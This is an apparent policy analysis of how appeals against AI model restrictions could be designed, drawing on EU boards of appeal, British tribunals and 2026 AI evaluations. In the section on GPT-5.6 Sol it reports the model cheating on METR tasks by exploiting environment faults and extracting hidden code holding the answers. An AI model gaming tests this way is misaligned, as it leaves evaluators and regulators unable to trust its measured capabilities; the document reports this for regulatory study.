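Congress could bring the hearing much closer to the nuclear model while leaving the final decision with the department. It could require a hearing on the record before a panel that included technical experts, and bar anyone who had worked on the order from advising the panel or the Secretary.

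## The view that a specialist body should hear appeals with limited powers

The experts on a nuclear licensing board hear a dispute before the regulator makes its final decision. A legislature can also place experts one stage later, on a permanent appeal body separate from the staff who made the decision. Some of its members would understand the technical evidence without help, so they could examine it more closely than a judge could. But the body would consider only the errors the applicant alleged and would not repeat the approval process. The European Union has created such bodies for several of its agencies. Britain kept a specialist tribunal for telecoms appeals but narrowed the questions it may consider.

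### The EU's boards of appeal

Some EU agencies can make technical decisions that bind companies. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can order manufacturers to run safety tests, the EU Aviation Safety Agency certifies aircraft designs, and the Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) decides certain cases that national energy regulators cannot agree on. Each agency has a board of appeal, and a company must appeal to the board before it can go to court.

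Three members decide each chemicals appeal. The board's procedural rules, *Organisation of the Board of Appeal* (2008), require at least one member to be legally qualified and at least one to be technically qualified. The technical members need substantial experience of assessing hazards, exposure or similar risks.

| | Chemicals | Aviation safety | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Three for each appeal | A chair and two others | Six, with experience of the energy sector |
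| If the appeal succeeds | The board decides itself or sends the case back | The board sends the case back | The board sends the case back |
| While the appeal continues | The decision is suspended | The decision applies unless the agency suspends it | The decision applies unless the board suspends it |

A company that loses before the board can sue in the General Court. To appeal again, it needs permission from the Court of Justice, which grants it only if the case raises an issue significant for the unity, consistency or development of EU law. The EU introduced this filter in 2019 because a board and a court would already have considered the case. Parrello and Angelini (2023), in *Brothers in arms*, describe a trade mark case that passed this filter, in which the Court of Justice agreed to consider how far the General Court may review a board's decision. *Legal review of the decisions adopted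 by the boards of appeals* explains that a 2024 reform extended the filter to more boards, including any independent board created after 1 May 2019.

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, not a separate agency, and has no board of appeal. A developer that objects to a Commission measure under the AI Act has to go straight to the General Court. Similarly, in chemicals law, the European Chemicals Agency's board of appeal can hear an appeal against an order to test a substance, but it cannot review the Commission's decisions on whether companies may keep using the most dangerous substances. EU legislators have therefore mostly used these boards to check technical orders, and have left broader choices about risk to the Commission and the courts.

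The boards do not review general rules either. In June 2025 the General Court held that the energy board cannot hear appeals against ACER's acts of general application. Under that approach, a developer could appeal to a board against the refusal of its own model, but would have to go to court to challenge a risk limit for all frontier models.

### Checking for errors in chemicals cases

Benpat is an additive that stops rubber in tyres and pipes from deteriorating. Germany evaluated it for the EU because of concern that it might persist in the environment, build up in living things and be toxic. In October 2015, after a committee of all the member states had agreed unanimously, ECHA ordered the manufacturers to test how benpat breaks down in surface water and, if that did not settle the matter, in sediment. Two companies appealed, and in September 2017 the board upheld most of the water test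 but cancelled the sediment test.

Germany argued that the board should not examine the science, because experts from every member state had agreed on the tests and two of the board's three members, possibly without any technical qualification, could overturn them. The General Court rejected this argument in *Germany v ECHA* (2019). The board has technical members so that companies can contest the science as well as the law, and it can review technical questions more intensively than a court. But it only considers whether the company's arguments show an error in the agency's decision, and does not evaluate the substance itself.

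On the same day, the court decided a case about BASF Grenzach's appeal to the board against a request for information on triclosan, an antibacterial used in consumer products. As ECHA's *For the first time, the General Court rules on decisions* explains, the company thought the board should have evaluated triclosan again from scratch. The court held that the board did not have to, and should mainly limit itself to the company's arguments.

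If the appeal board of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) finds an error, it can exercise any of the agency's powers or send the case back. The court said in the benpat case that the board must first consider the role of the member states. Where the law requires their agreement before the original decision, the board should ask whether making a new decision without them would defeat the law's purpose. An AI statute could use the same rule to protect a choice it gives to a minister. The AI appeal board could correct a test result itself, but would send the case back if the correction left a question about acceptable risk.

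The main drawback of the benpat appeal was the delay. The board took more than 20 months to decide, and the appeal suspended ECHA's order throughout. The board then moved the deadline for the remaining test results from April 2018 to March 2020. *Advancing REACH* (2021), a report from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, considers three ways to make chemicals appeals more efficient: setting tighter deadlines, letting the board make interim orders, and narrowing the review.

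In this case, automatic suspension let the companies put off tests for a possible hazard. For an AI model, the effect of automatic suspension would depend on the decision under appeal. If a regulator recalled a dangerous model, automatic suspension would return it to customers before anyone had reviewed the evidence. The aviation and energy rules are safer for recalls, because an order stays in force unless someone decides to suspend it.

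### Aquind and the energy board

The energy board decided its most important case much faster, but the General Court later held that the board had not looked closely enough. Aquind wanted to build an electricity cable between England and France and asked for an exemption from some of the rules for such cables. One condition was that the project be so risky that nobody would invest without the exemption. The French and British regulators could not agree, so the decision passed to ACER. In June 2018 ACER accepted that Aquind met all the other conditions but refused the exemption because the company had not proved the risk.

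Aquind appealed to ACER's Board of Appeal, which had two months to decide. The General Court's judgment in T-735/18 (2020) describes a hearing at which five experts gave evidence for the company. The board nevertheless held that, because ACER's assessment was complex, it could intervene only if the agency had made a manifest (obvious) error. EU judges use this test because they are not economists or engineers, but the board adopted it even though its own members had to have experience in the energy sector.

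The General Court annulled the board's decision in November 2020, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in March 2023. According to the Court of Justice's published summary of the judgment, the energy regulation did not limit the board to looking for manifest errors, and the EU had created boards with technical members so that they could deal with technical disputes. The court also reasoned that if both the board and the General Court looked only for manifest errors, a company would get only a "limited review of a limited review", which would not protect its rights effectively.

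The chemicals cases and *Aquind* are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the 2019 judgments mainly concern which parts of a decision a board must examine, while *Aquind* concerns how closely it must examine them. If a developer challenged only how a regulator had recruited the participants in a trial, a board following both would examine the recruitment fully, without presuming that the regulator was right, and would not review the rest of the evaluation.

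The meaning of a full review is less clear when good scientists disagree. *The rise of complex decision-making in the European Union* (2023) suggests that boards should review a decision more strictly where experts agree and give the agency more room where they do not, using their own expertise to judge which questions are really uncertain. This is sensible, but it would limit what a board could do for AI developers. Experts could probably agree on whether a tester had switched off a model's safeguards. They would be much more likely to disagree about whether success in a laboratory predicts real attacks, and the board would have to give the regulator considerable room on that question.

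Aquind won on the standard of review but gained little from it. When the case returned to the board in 2021, Britain had left the EU, and the board held that it could no longer decide on the exemption. Aquind then claimed damages, including lost profits that it put at more than £130 million a year from transmission alone. The General Court (2025) rejected the claim in June. It found that the board had broken the law by doing too little, but that the breach was not serious enough for compensation because the law had been unclear. MLex's *Aquind appeals ACER’s interconnector exemption refusal to EU's top court* reports that the company has appealed.

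Legislators also weakened the energy board in 2019. It now has four months to decide, but it can only confirm a decision or send it back. The General Court (2023) held that the board must still review technical questions fully. That case began when ACER chose an online platform for booking gas pipeline capacity on the German–Polish border. The board annulled the choice because ACER could not prove that it had told the bidders its criteria. ACER reran the competition and chose a different bidder in August 2019. The operator of the first platform appealed, but the board looked only for manifest errors and rejected the appeal. The court found this limited review unlawful four years after the second choice, which was to last three years at most.

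### Narrower appeals in Britain

Until 2017, telecoms companies could appeal most decisions by Ofcom, the communications regulator, on the merits to Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal. The tribunal sits in panels of three, normally a lawyer and two members who may be economists, accountants or other specialists. It considered only the grounds in the company's appeal, so it already worked somewhat like an EU board. In a 2008 case, the Court of Appeal doubted that EU law required a "fully equipped duplicate regulatory body" to hear telecoms appeals. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required the tribunal to apply the same principles as a court on judicial review.

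The government argued that merits appeals took too long and cost too much, and that companies with large legal budgets could use them to delay decisions that would benefit consumers. It wanted the tribunal to check Ofcom's decisions for material mistakes instead of asking whether a different answer would be better. Large telecoms companies objected that Ofcom's decisions could cost them hundreds of millions of pounds, and that judicial review might leave a serious economic mistake in place if Ofcom had given rational reasons for it. The tribunal had also criticised earlier plans to narrow its reviews.

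In 2017, under the old law, the tribunal held that Ofcom had wrongly defined the market for business communications lines, which removed the basis for an order that BT rent unused fibre-optic cable to its rivals. Judicial review usually gives a regulator wide latitude on expert judgements such as market definition. In 2022, under the new law, the tribunal dismissed a challenge by CityFibre, a smaller network, to Ofcom's decision not to block discounts by BT's network business. CityFibre might have lost under the old law too, so the two cases do not show that the change made appeals less successful.

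There is little good evidence on whether the change led to fewer or faster appeals. Counting cases would not settle this, because companies also appeal less when Ofcom makes fewer controversial decisions. Hamilton and Padley (2025), in *Challenging regulatory decisions*, found only one judicial review judgment under Britain's new subsidy law by March 2025, but that law had never allowed merits appeals, so there is nothing to compare the figure with.

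Parliament took a more selective approach in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, designate a very large technology company as having "strategic market status" and then impose conduct requirements on it. The company can challenge the designation and the requirements only on judicial review principles. But if the authority fines the company, the tribunal can review the penalty on the merits and substitute a different one. Some members of the House of Lords wanted judicial review for penalties too, because they feared companies would use penalty appeals to reargue the rest of the case.

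Hamilton and Padley point out that the National Security and Investment Act 2021 makes the same distinction. Courts can only judicially review a minister's decision to block the purchase of a sensitive company, but they can hear a full appeal on the merits against a fine under the Act. A British law on AI models could easily follow these examples and, like the EU AI Act, allow a fuller challenge to a fine than to a restriction.

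*Aquind* exposes a weakness in the British arrangement, which is that Parliament makes limited use of economists' expertise when it appoints them to a tribunal that can decide only whether a decision was lawful and rational. But the British tribunal is in effect the first court to hear the case, so a company does not go through two limited reviews of the facts, as Aquind did. An expert panel can also help with judicial review by noticing when a regulator's explanation makes no technical sense.

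### Full powers and respect for the first decision

An appeal body can have full powers and still give weight to the original decision. In *Hope and Glory* (2011), the leading English case, Westminster council barred a Soho pub's customers from taking drinks outside after 6 p.m., after neighbours complained about noise. The owner appealed to a magistrates' court, which heard the evidence again and could make any decision open to the council. The Court of Appeal agreed with the district judge that the owner had to show the council was wrong. It said the weight given to the council's reasons would depend on how full and clear they were, what kind of question was in dispute and what new evidence had emerged.

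Tribunals still use this approach for licences. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Wai Kwan Nai v The Registrar of Approved Driving Instructors* (2026), a trainee driving instructor appealed after the registrar refused him a third temporary licence. The judge could consider new evidence and make whatever order he saw fit, but he placed the burden of proof on Mr Nai and gave careful attention to the registrar's reasons, because Parliament had given the registrar the job of deciding first. He dismissed the appeal. By then Mr Nai had kept his second licence for about six extra months, because the law extended it while he appealed.

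Under the approach in *Hope and Glory*, an appeal body would give more weight to a regulator's decision about an AI model if the regulator had explained it. If the regulator published its test method, answered the developer's objections and gave full reasons, the appeal body would need strong evidence to disagree. It would give much less weight to an unexplained letter like the one that shut down Fable 5. The body could also respect a policy choice about acceptable risk while making its own findings on simple facts.

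The same powers can allow a tribunal to uphold a badly reasoned refusal. SPS Logistics applied for a licence to operate goods vehicles from a site in Northern Ireland, and the Department for Infrastructure refused. In *SPS Logistics Limited* (2026), the Upper Tribunal found that the department had given the wrong reason for rejecting the site. But the site was oversubscribed, which made it unsuitable under another part of the statute, so the refusal stood. An American court would normally send such a case back to the agency.

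The tribunal in the *SPS* case criticised the department for not addressing the other requirements for a licence. The company could not tell whether it met them, so it did not know whether a new application was worthwhile. An AI regulator could cause the same problem by refusing a model because of a biological risk without deciding whether its cyber safeguards were adequate.

In a case two months earlier, an appeal body used new evidence to correct a mistake. The department had refused Thomas and Joan Megarry a licence because they had not supplied information or advertised their application in a newspaper. According to the Upper Tribunal's *Thomas Megarry and Joan Megarry (T)* (2026), they then explained personal circumstances the department had not known about, and the department accepted that its refusal had been "plainly wrong". The tribunal set the refusal aside but sent the application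 back to the department for a fresh decision.

### A limited appeal over an AI model

A limited appeal body for AI models might have three members, including a lawyer and someone with experience of testing models. It would ask the developer to identify a mistake that could have changed the result, and then examine that part of the evidence for itself. It would accept the regulator's lawful policy on risk. If it found a mistake, it would substitute its own decision when only one result was possible and otherwise send the case back to the regulator. The table applies this design to complaints about the hypothetical 25% limit.

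| The developer's complaint | What the body would do |
|---|---|
| The "novices" had laboratory training | Examine who took part and decide whether the regulator was wrong to count them |
| The testers switched off the safeguards by mistake | Find out whether they did |
| The limit should be 35% | Apply the 25% limit if it is lawful |
| A new test after the refusal shows a safer model | Normally send the test to the regulator |

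A specialist body with limited powers would correct an important fault of judicial review, because it could reject the regulator's view of the participants even if that view was rational. It would also avoid much of the objection to a full tribunal, because its members would not choose an acceptable level of risk or repeat the parts of the evaluation that nobody disputed.

But the developer might still not get a licence even if the body rejected the regulator's 30% result. The developer's own trial was too small to show with 95% confidence that the model was below the limit. If the law required that proof, the refusal would stand, much as the refusal in *SPS Logistics* did. If the law left the regulator to decide how much doubt to accept, the body would have to send the case back. A full merits tribunal could consider a third trial and make the final decision.

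A badly designed limited appeal could combine the cost of a technical hearing with the frustration of judicial review, especially if the body can only send cases back, like the energy board since 2019. The parties may also still go to court afterwards. Agence Europe's *General Court interprets EU rules on allocation of cross-border costs* reports on a dispute over the cost of electricity congestion. ACER made its decision in November 2020, the energy board took about six months to confirm it, and the General Court annulled the board's decision in September 2024.

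The legislature can reduce these risks when it creates the body. It should state the standard of review, since Aquind spent more than four years in litigation over the standard the energy board had to apply. It should also require the regulator to rule on every possible ground for refusal in its first decision. If the regulator found only one ground and that ground failed on appeal, the body could grant the licence instead of sending the application back.

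## Whether a reviewer can judge AI test evidence better than the regulator

All the alternatives to judicial review let a second body reject a regulator's reading of the test evidence even when that reading is rational. That power is useful only if the second body tends to reach better answers than the regulator. Two evaluations from 2026 show how hard it can be to judge such evidence, because even the people who ran the tests could not reduce the results to one number.

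### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, either by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

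| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, but it based that on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared.

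If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would fall below the limit under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. The regulator and OpenAI could agree about everything the model did in the test and still disagree about whether the law applied.

### GPT-6 Astra on two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 measures whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

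The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result on the Standard harness. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

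Developers had already challenged the choice of harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official set-up understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them. A regulator with a single pass mark would have to choose between them.

### Errors, methods and acceptable risk

A reviewer could easily correct some mistakes. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. If a regulator made that comparison when refusing a model, a careful reader could show that the comparison was wrong without running any tests. METR (2026) found a smaller error of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had counted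 one missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey about whether its model could automate their research.

Choices of method are harder, but a reviewer can sometimes settle them by looking at the law's purpose. If the law is about what customers could do with a released model, the Provider Adapter score is more relevant, as long as customers can use the same features. If the regulator wants to treat rival companies alike, it should use the Standard harness. For a regulator worried about cyberattacks, Sol's cheating is partly evidence of the danger, since finding hidden code is a hacking skill. But counting it as a success overstates the model's horizon, because stealing the answer to a 20-hour task does not show that the model can do 20 hours of work.

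Sometimes neither the law nor the data can settle which method is right. METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main estimate that benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A tribunal could replace the regulator's assumption with its own, but it would have no strong reason to call the new one correct.

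The choice of tasks can matter just as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Yet even METR's lowest estimate for Sol implies it could complete half of a set of much longer software tasks. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because software tasks with a clear test of success are easier for models than much of a laboratory's daily work.

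| Dispute | Type | What a second body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two scores came from the same harness | Error | The right comparison |
| Whether Sol took a hidden answer in a particular task | Error | A fresh look at the record of the run |
| Whether cheating counts as failure | Method | A rule that fits the purpose of the law |
| Which assumption about task difficulty to use | Method | A range, and perhaps nothing better |
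| How long a horizon is too dangerous | Acceptable risk | Nothing that the evidence can supply |

### What outside reviewers have found

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing to merits review of AI evidence so far. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and described a doubling as plausible. METR read both versions and said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

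This is good evidence that a second body can improve on the first account. But METR was checking a company's report about itself, not an independent regulator's decision, and it had private data that other outsiders lacked. A regulator with the same access might have reached METR's view without an appeal.

METR's staff did not all agree either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought from reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her remark was not limited to the July models, so it does not directly contradict the official review. Still, if a developer's licence had depended on that threshold, its appeal might have succeeded or failed according to which METR researcher heard it.

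The earlier review, of the February report, shows how later evidence can justify a conclusion that was badly supported at first. METR thought the staff survey was too small and too badly framed to show much about the risk. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the claim that the risk was very low. It accepted the claim because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field. A merits tribunal could have upheld an approval on the same basis, while a court would have had good reason to send the decision back to the regulator.

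### Bazelon and Leventhal

American judges had a similar argument in the 1970s. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, and manufacturers of lead additives sued. The studies did not establish how much of the lead in people's blood came from car exhausts. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority held that the agency could act on a significant risk to health without proving that exhaust lead had already made people ill.

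Chief Judge David Bazelon and Judge Harold Leventhal both voted to uphold the order but disagreed about how a court should deal with the science. Bazelon thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to assess scientific evidence themselves. He wanted courts to make agencies follow a procedure that exposed their reasoning to scientists and the public. Leventhal replied that Congress had told judges to review these decisions, so they had to learn enough of the science to do it. Without understanding the studies, a judge could not tell whether the agency's conclusion was rational.

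In a dispute over Sol, Bazelon would probably have wanted the regulator to publish all three estimates, explain its rule on cheating and answer criticism from other evaluators. Leventhal would also have studied why the estimates differed and asked whether the regulator's choice was reasonable. If it was, he would have accepted it even if he preferred another.

The Supreme Court restricted Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), holding that courts generally cannot make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. The review in *State Farm* is closer to Leventhal's approach. But neither judge wanted the court to decide the scientific question again, as a merits tribunal would. Bazelon's objection is stronger against a tribunal of generalists than against a court, because a tribunal may have to choose the best estimate, while a court can uphold the regulator without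 doing so.

### Why changed decisions do not prove better ones

Supporters of merits review often point to how many decisions tribunals change. In Australia that proportion varies greatly by type of case, and people who challenge decisions about disability support have obtained a change much more often than people refused protection visas. Many disability cases settle after the applicant produces a new medical report, so the agency agrees to a different decision on evidence its staff had never seen. The higher rate of change therefore does not mean that disability officials make more mistakes.

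People also choose which decisions to challenge. If only applicants with strong cases appeal, the tribunal may change half the decisions it reviews even though officials get nearly all their decisions right. If appeals are free and delay an unwelcome result, people will bring many weak cases and the tribunal will change a smaller share of the decisions it reviews.

Even without those problems, a high rate of change could result from chance. Suppose a regulator and a tribunal each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 32% of cases, and the tribunal will be right in half of those, so it would change almost a third of the decisions without improving overall accuracy. If the tribunal were right 90% of the time, it would change fewer decisions, 26%, but about seven in ten of the changes would be improvements.

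Studies of American adjudicators suggest that outcomes depend heavily on who happens to hear the case. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, examined about 140,000 asylum decisions by immigration judges and compared how judges in the same court treated applicants from the same country. One judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88%.

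Differences between applicants explain some of the variation in such comparisons. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, therefore controlled for factors such as nationality and whether the applicant had a lawyer. It estimated that a typical applicant resisting deportation still had a chance of success that varied by 57 percentage points depending on the judge. In 2017 it used a similar method for disability benefits and found a range of up to 46 points.

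Technical rules do not guarantee agreement, although reviewers might agree more often about AI evidence because it consists more of records and statistics than of personal testimony. *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), by the law professor Daniel Ho, describes an experiment in which pairs of food inspectors near Seattle visited the same premises together and recorded violations separately. They disagreed about 60% of the time. An AI tribunal would also need to check its consistency, for example by giving some files to two panels.

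### Four ways to supply the missing expertise

Including technical members on the panel is probably the best remedy for mistakes in reading evidence. Someone who has run evaluations would know to ask which test harness produced a score, even if neither side's lawyer raised it. But that member's private opinion may decide the case without either side having a chance to answer it, so the panel should tell the parties about any technical doubt before it rules.

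An expert appointed by the court or tribunal gives evidence openly, so the parties can challenge it. American federal judges have long been able to appoint one, but only about a fifth of those surveyed for the Federal Judicial Center in the early 1990s had ever done so. In the best-known later example, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists in 1996 to examine claims that silicone breast implants caused disease, and they reported two years later. An AI model may be obsolete after two years, so a tribunal would do better to keep a list of experts who have already disclosed their interests.

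Fresh tests are most useful when neither side's existing evidence answers the question. They can also be cheap compared with the value of releasing a frontier model. The two Astra runs that produced 62.7% and 99.9% cost about $45,000 in total. Trials with human participants are more expensive. If a model's true success rate were 18% and the limit were 25%, the tribunal would need roughly 280 novices, rather than the 50 in the invented refusal case, to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below the limit.

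A new test can also change the behaviour it measures. METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the tribunal might see different behaviour if it closed the loopholes and reworded Sol's tasks. Some newer tests also rely on human judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs, considering none of them useful. A tribunal that repeated that test with different researchers would get a second opinion, which might be no more reliable.

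The other remedies depend on access to the model and the underlying records. For its evaluation of Sol, METR received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's raw reasoning, which helps in judging whether any cheating was deliberate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of Anthropic's August report, was much thinner and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A tribunal should therefore have the legal power to compel access to the model, the test records and the people who ran the tests.

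### Whether there are enough independent experts

METR is one of the world's best-known evaluators, yet The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes it as a 30-person nonprofit. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but receives free computing credits from them. METR warned that the public should not treat its work on Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to stop it from publishing conclusions based on private information.

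A statute could remove that kind of veto more easily than it could increase the number of evaluators. Four technical members for a tribunal would be equivalent to more than a tenth of METR's staff. If the regulator had hired METR to test the model, nobody who had worked on that test could fairly hear the appeal. Many of the other qualified people work for developers, own shares in them or hope to join them. Government testing institutes employ others, but in many countries the institute would be advising the regulator.

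A body that hears perhaps a dozen cases a year could work despite the shortage. It could use part-time members, as American nuclear licensing boards do, and recruit statisticians, security researchers and academics who have no ties to the company in the case. It could also borrow evaluators from another country. All of them would have to sell any shares in AI developers and wait before joining one. Statisticians would be especially useful because they could spot the weakness of a small trial without having worked on frontier models. It would be much harder to find people who know how the newest models behave but have never relied on a developer for access.

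### A test of the reviewers

Later events sometimes show whether a regulator was right. Average blood lead in the United States fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980 as refiners put less lead in gasoline, which supported the EPA's view that lead from car exhausts was getting into people's blood. A refused AI model provides no such evidence, because nobody gets to use it. An approved model that causes no disaster proves little about whether the risk was acceptable.

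A government could instead test the reviewers before giving them the power to replace decisions. It could prepare several hundred evaluation files, some sound and some with planted faults, such as a safeguard left switched off or a score from the wrong test harness. It would then randomly assign the files to generalist judges, panels with technical members, and regulatory staff who had not worked on them. For some files, the best available answer would come from a much larger test that the participants had not seen.

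If the technical panels found clearly more of the faults than the regulator's staff did, without rejecting sound tests more often, that would support letting them replace the regulator's findings of fact. If fresh staff inside the regulator did equally well, that would be a reason to separate roles within the regulator rather than create a new tribunal. If the panels disagreed with one another as often as with the regulator, a second decision would mostly give the losing side another chance. The experiment could not show who should decide how much risk to accept.

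## Whether review can be quick enough and can handle secret evidence

Even a panel that found every fault in a regulator's tests would be of little use if it ruled too late or if officials withheld the evidence. Both risks are real for AI models. The US government kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days, less time than most tribunals need to arrange a hearing. It also uses secret benchmarks to decide which models to examine.

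### The calendar under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for both the Secretary of Commerce and the developer. The table shows the timeline, in days from service of a provisional order, if each side uses all the time the bill allows.

| Day | If the developer seeks a hearing | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provisional order takes effect | Provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day to apply | Time to apply runs out |
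| 11 | No change | Secretary can issue a final order, which opens the way to court |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision | No change |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | The same |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it | The same |

A developer that applies on day 10 may have to wait until day 45 for ordinary court review. Applying on day 1 helps a little, because the Secretary must then decide by day 31 and the provisional order lapses a week later. The Secretary has some incentive to meet that deadline, because an undecided application blocks a final order. If the Secretary has still not ruled on day 45, the restriction ends, and the Secretary cannot impose another provisional order on the same facts.

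Skipping the hearing could bring court review forward by about a month, but only if the Secretary chooses to issue a final order early. Otherwise the provisional order can run to day 45, and the developer will have given up its chance to see the evidence and make the Secretary justify the order. A developer that has already fixed its safeguards might get a quicker answer by applying for rescission, which the Secretary must decide within 14 days.

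The exception in paragraph (k)(7) lets a developer bring some constitutional claims from the first day. For example, the developer could argue that Congress may not close a business for 45 days without giving it access to a judge. That case would be hard to win, because courts have long let the government act first in an emergency.

Once a developer challenges a final order, the district court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the bill sets no deadline for judgment. If the developer sued on day 45 and won on day 105, it would escape only the last 30 days of the order. If the Secretary had renewed the order in the meantime, the developer might also have to amend its case, because each renewal is based on new findings and counts as a new final order.

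### Models change faster than cases end

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability, found that 17 models led its index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. A provisional order could therefore last nearly as long as a typical lead, and a provisional order followed by one final order could last longer than any of the 17 leads.

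A model can still be valuable after it loses the lead. Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error. Fable 5 never led the index (Epoch scored it at 161.00 and the earlier GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29), yet a customer sued over losing it. A late ruling could also help the developer's newer products, because an order under the FRONTIER Act covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary says otherwise.

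Even so, ordinary merits review is much slower. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Caseload Report* (2026) gives a median of 63 weeks for cases that ended in July 2026. Migration cases account for much of that delay. Cases about regulation and discipline, probably the closest category to an AI licence, took a median of 22 weeks, but only 30 of them ended that month, and the figures include settled cases. A contested hearing with rival experts and a new trial would probably take longer.

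The Administrative Review Tribunal aims to finish 80% of its general cases within a year. Its priorities for 2026–27 are welfare payments, child support, access to disability support, and visas refused or cancelled on character grounds. The Tribunal says it prioritises the character cases partly because of statutory requirements, so an AI law could secure similar priority for AI cases by setting a deadline for deciding them.

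Cases at Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal vary widely in length. BT waited more than a year for the 2017 ruling against Ofcom's decision of April 2016. But when Microsoft appealed in May 2023 against a ban on its purchase of Activision Blizzard, a games company, the tribunal scheduled a full hearing for late July, although the competition regulator had asked for October. The companies restructured the deal before the hearing. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2026) reported that its cases grew in number and complexity in 2024–25 and that some took longer, so an AI developer could not count on the speed Microsoft was offered.

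### Why a stay can matter more than the standard of review

A developer that gets a stay on day 50 can sell its model while the case continues, even if the court will review the order only for irrationality. Without a stay, a developer that wins a full merits review in week 30 may be allowed to sell its model only after customers have replaced it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that federal courts sometimes cannot fully consider a case before the disputed events are over.

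American judges deciding whether to stay a government decision during review generally follow the test in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). They ask whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure others, and where the public interest lies. When the government is the opponent, judges treat the last two questions as one. Lost sales often do not count as irreparable harm, though some judges count them if the company could never recover the money from the government.

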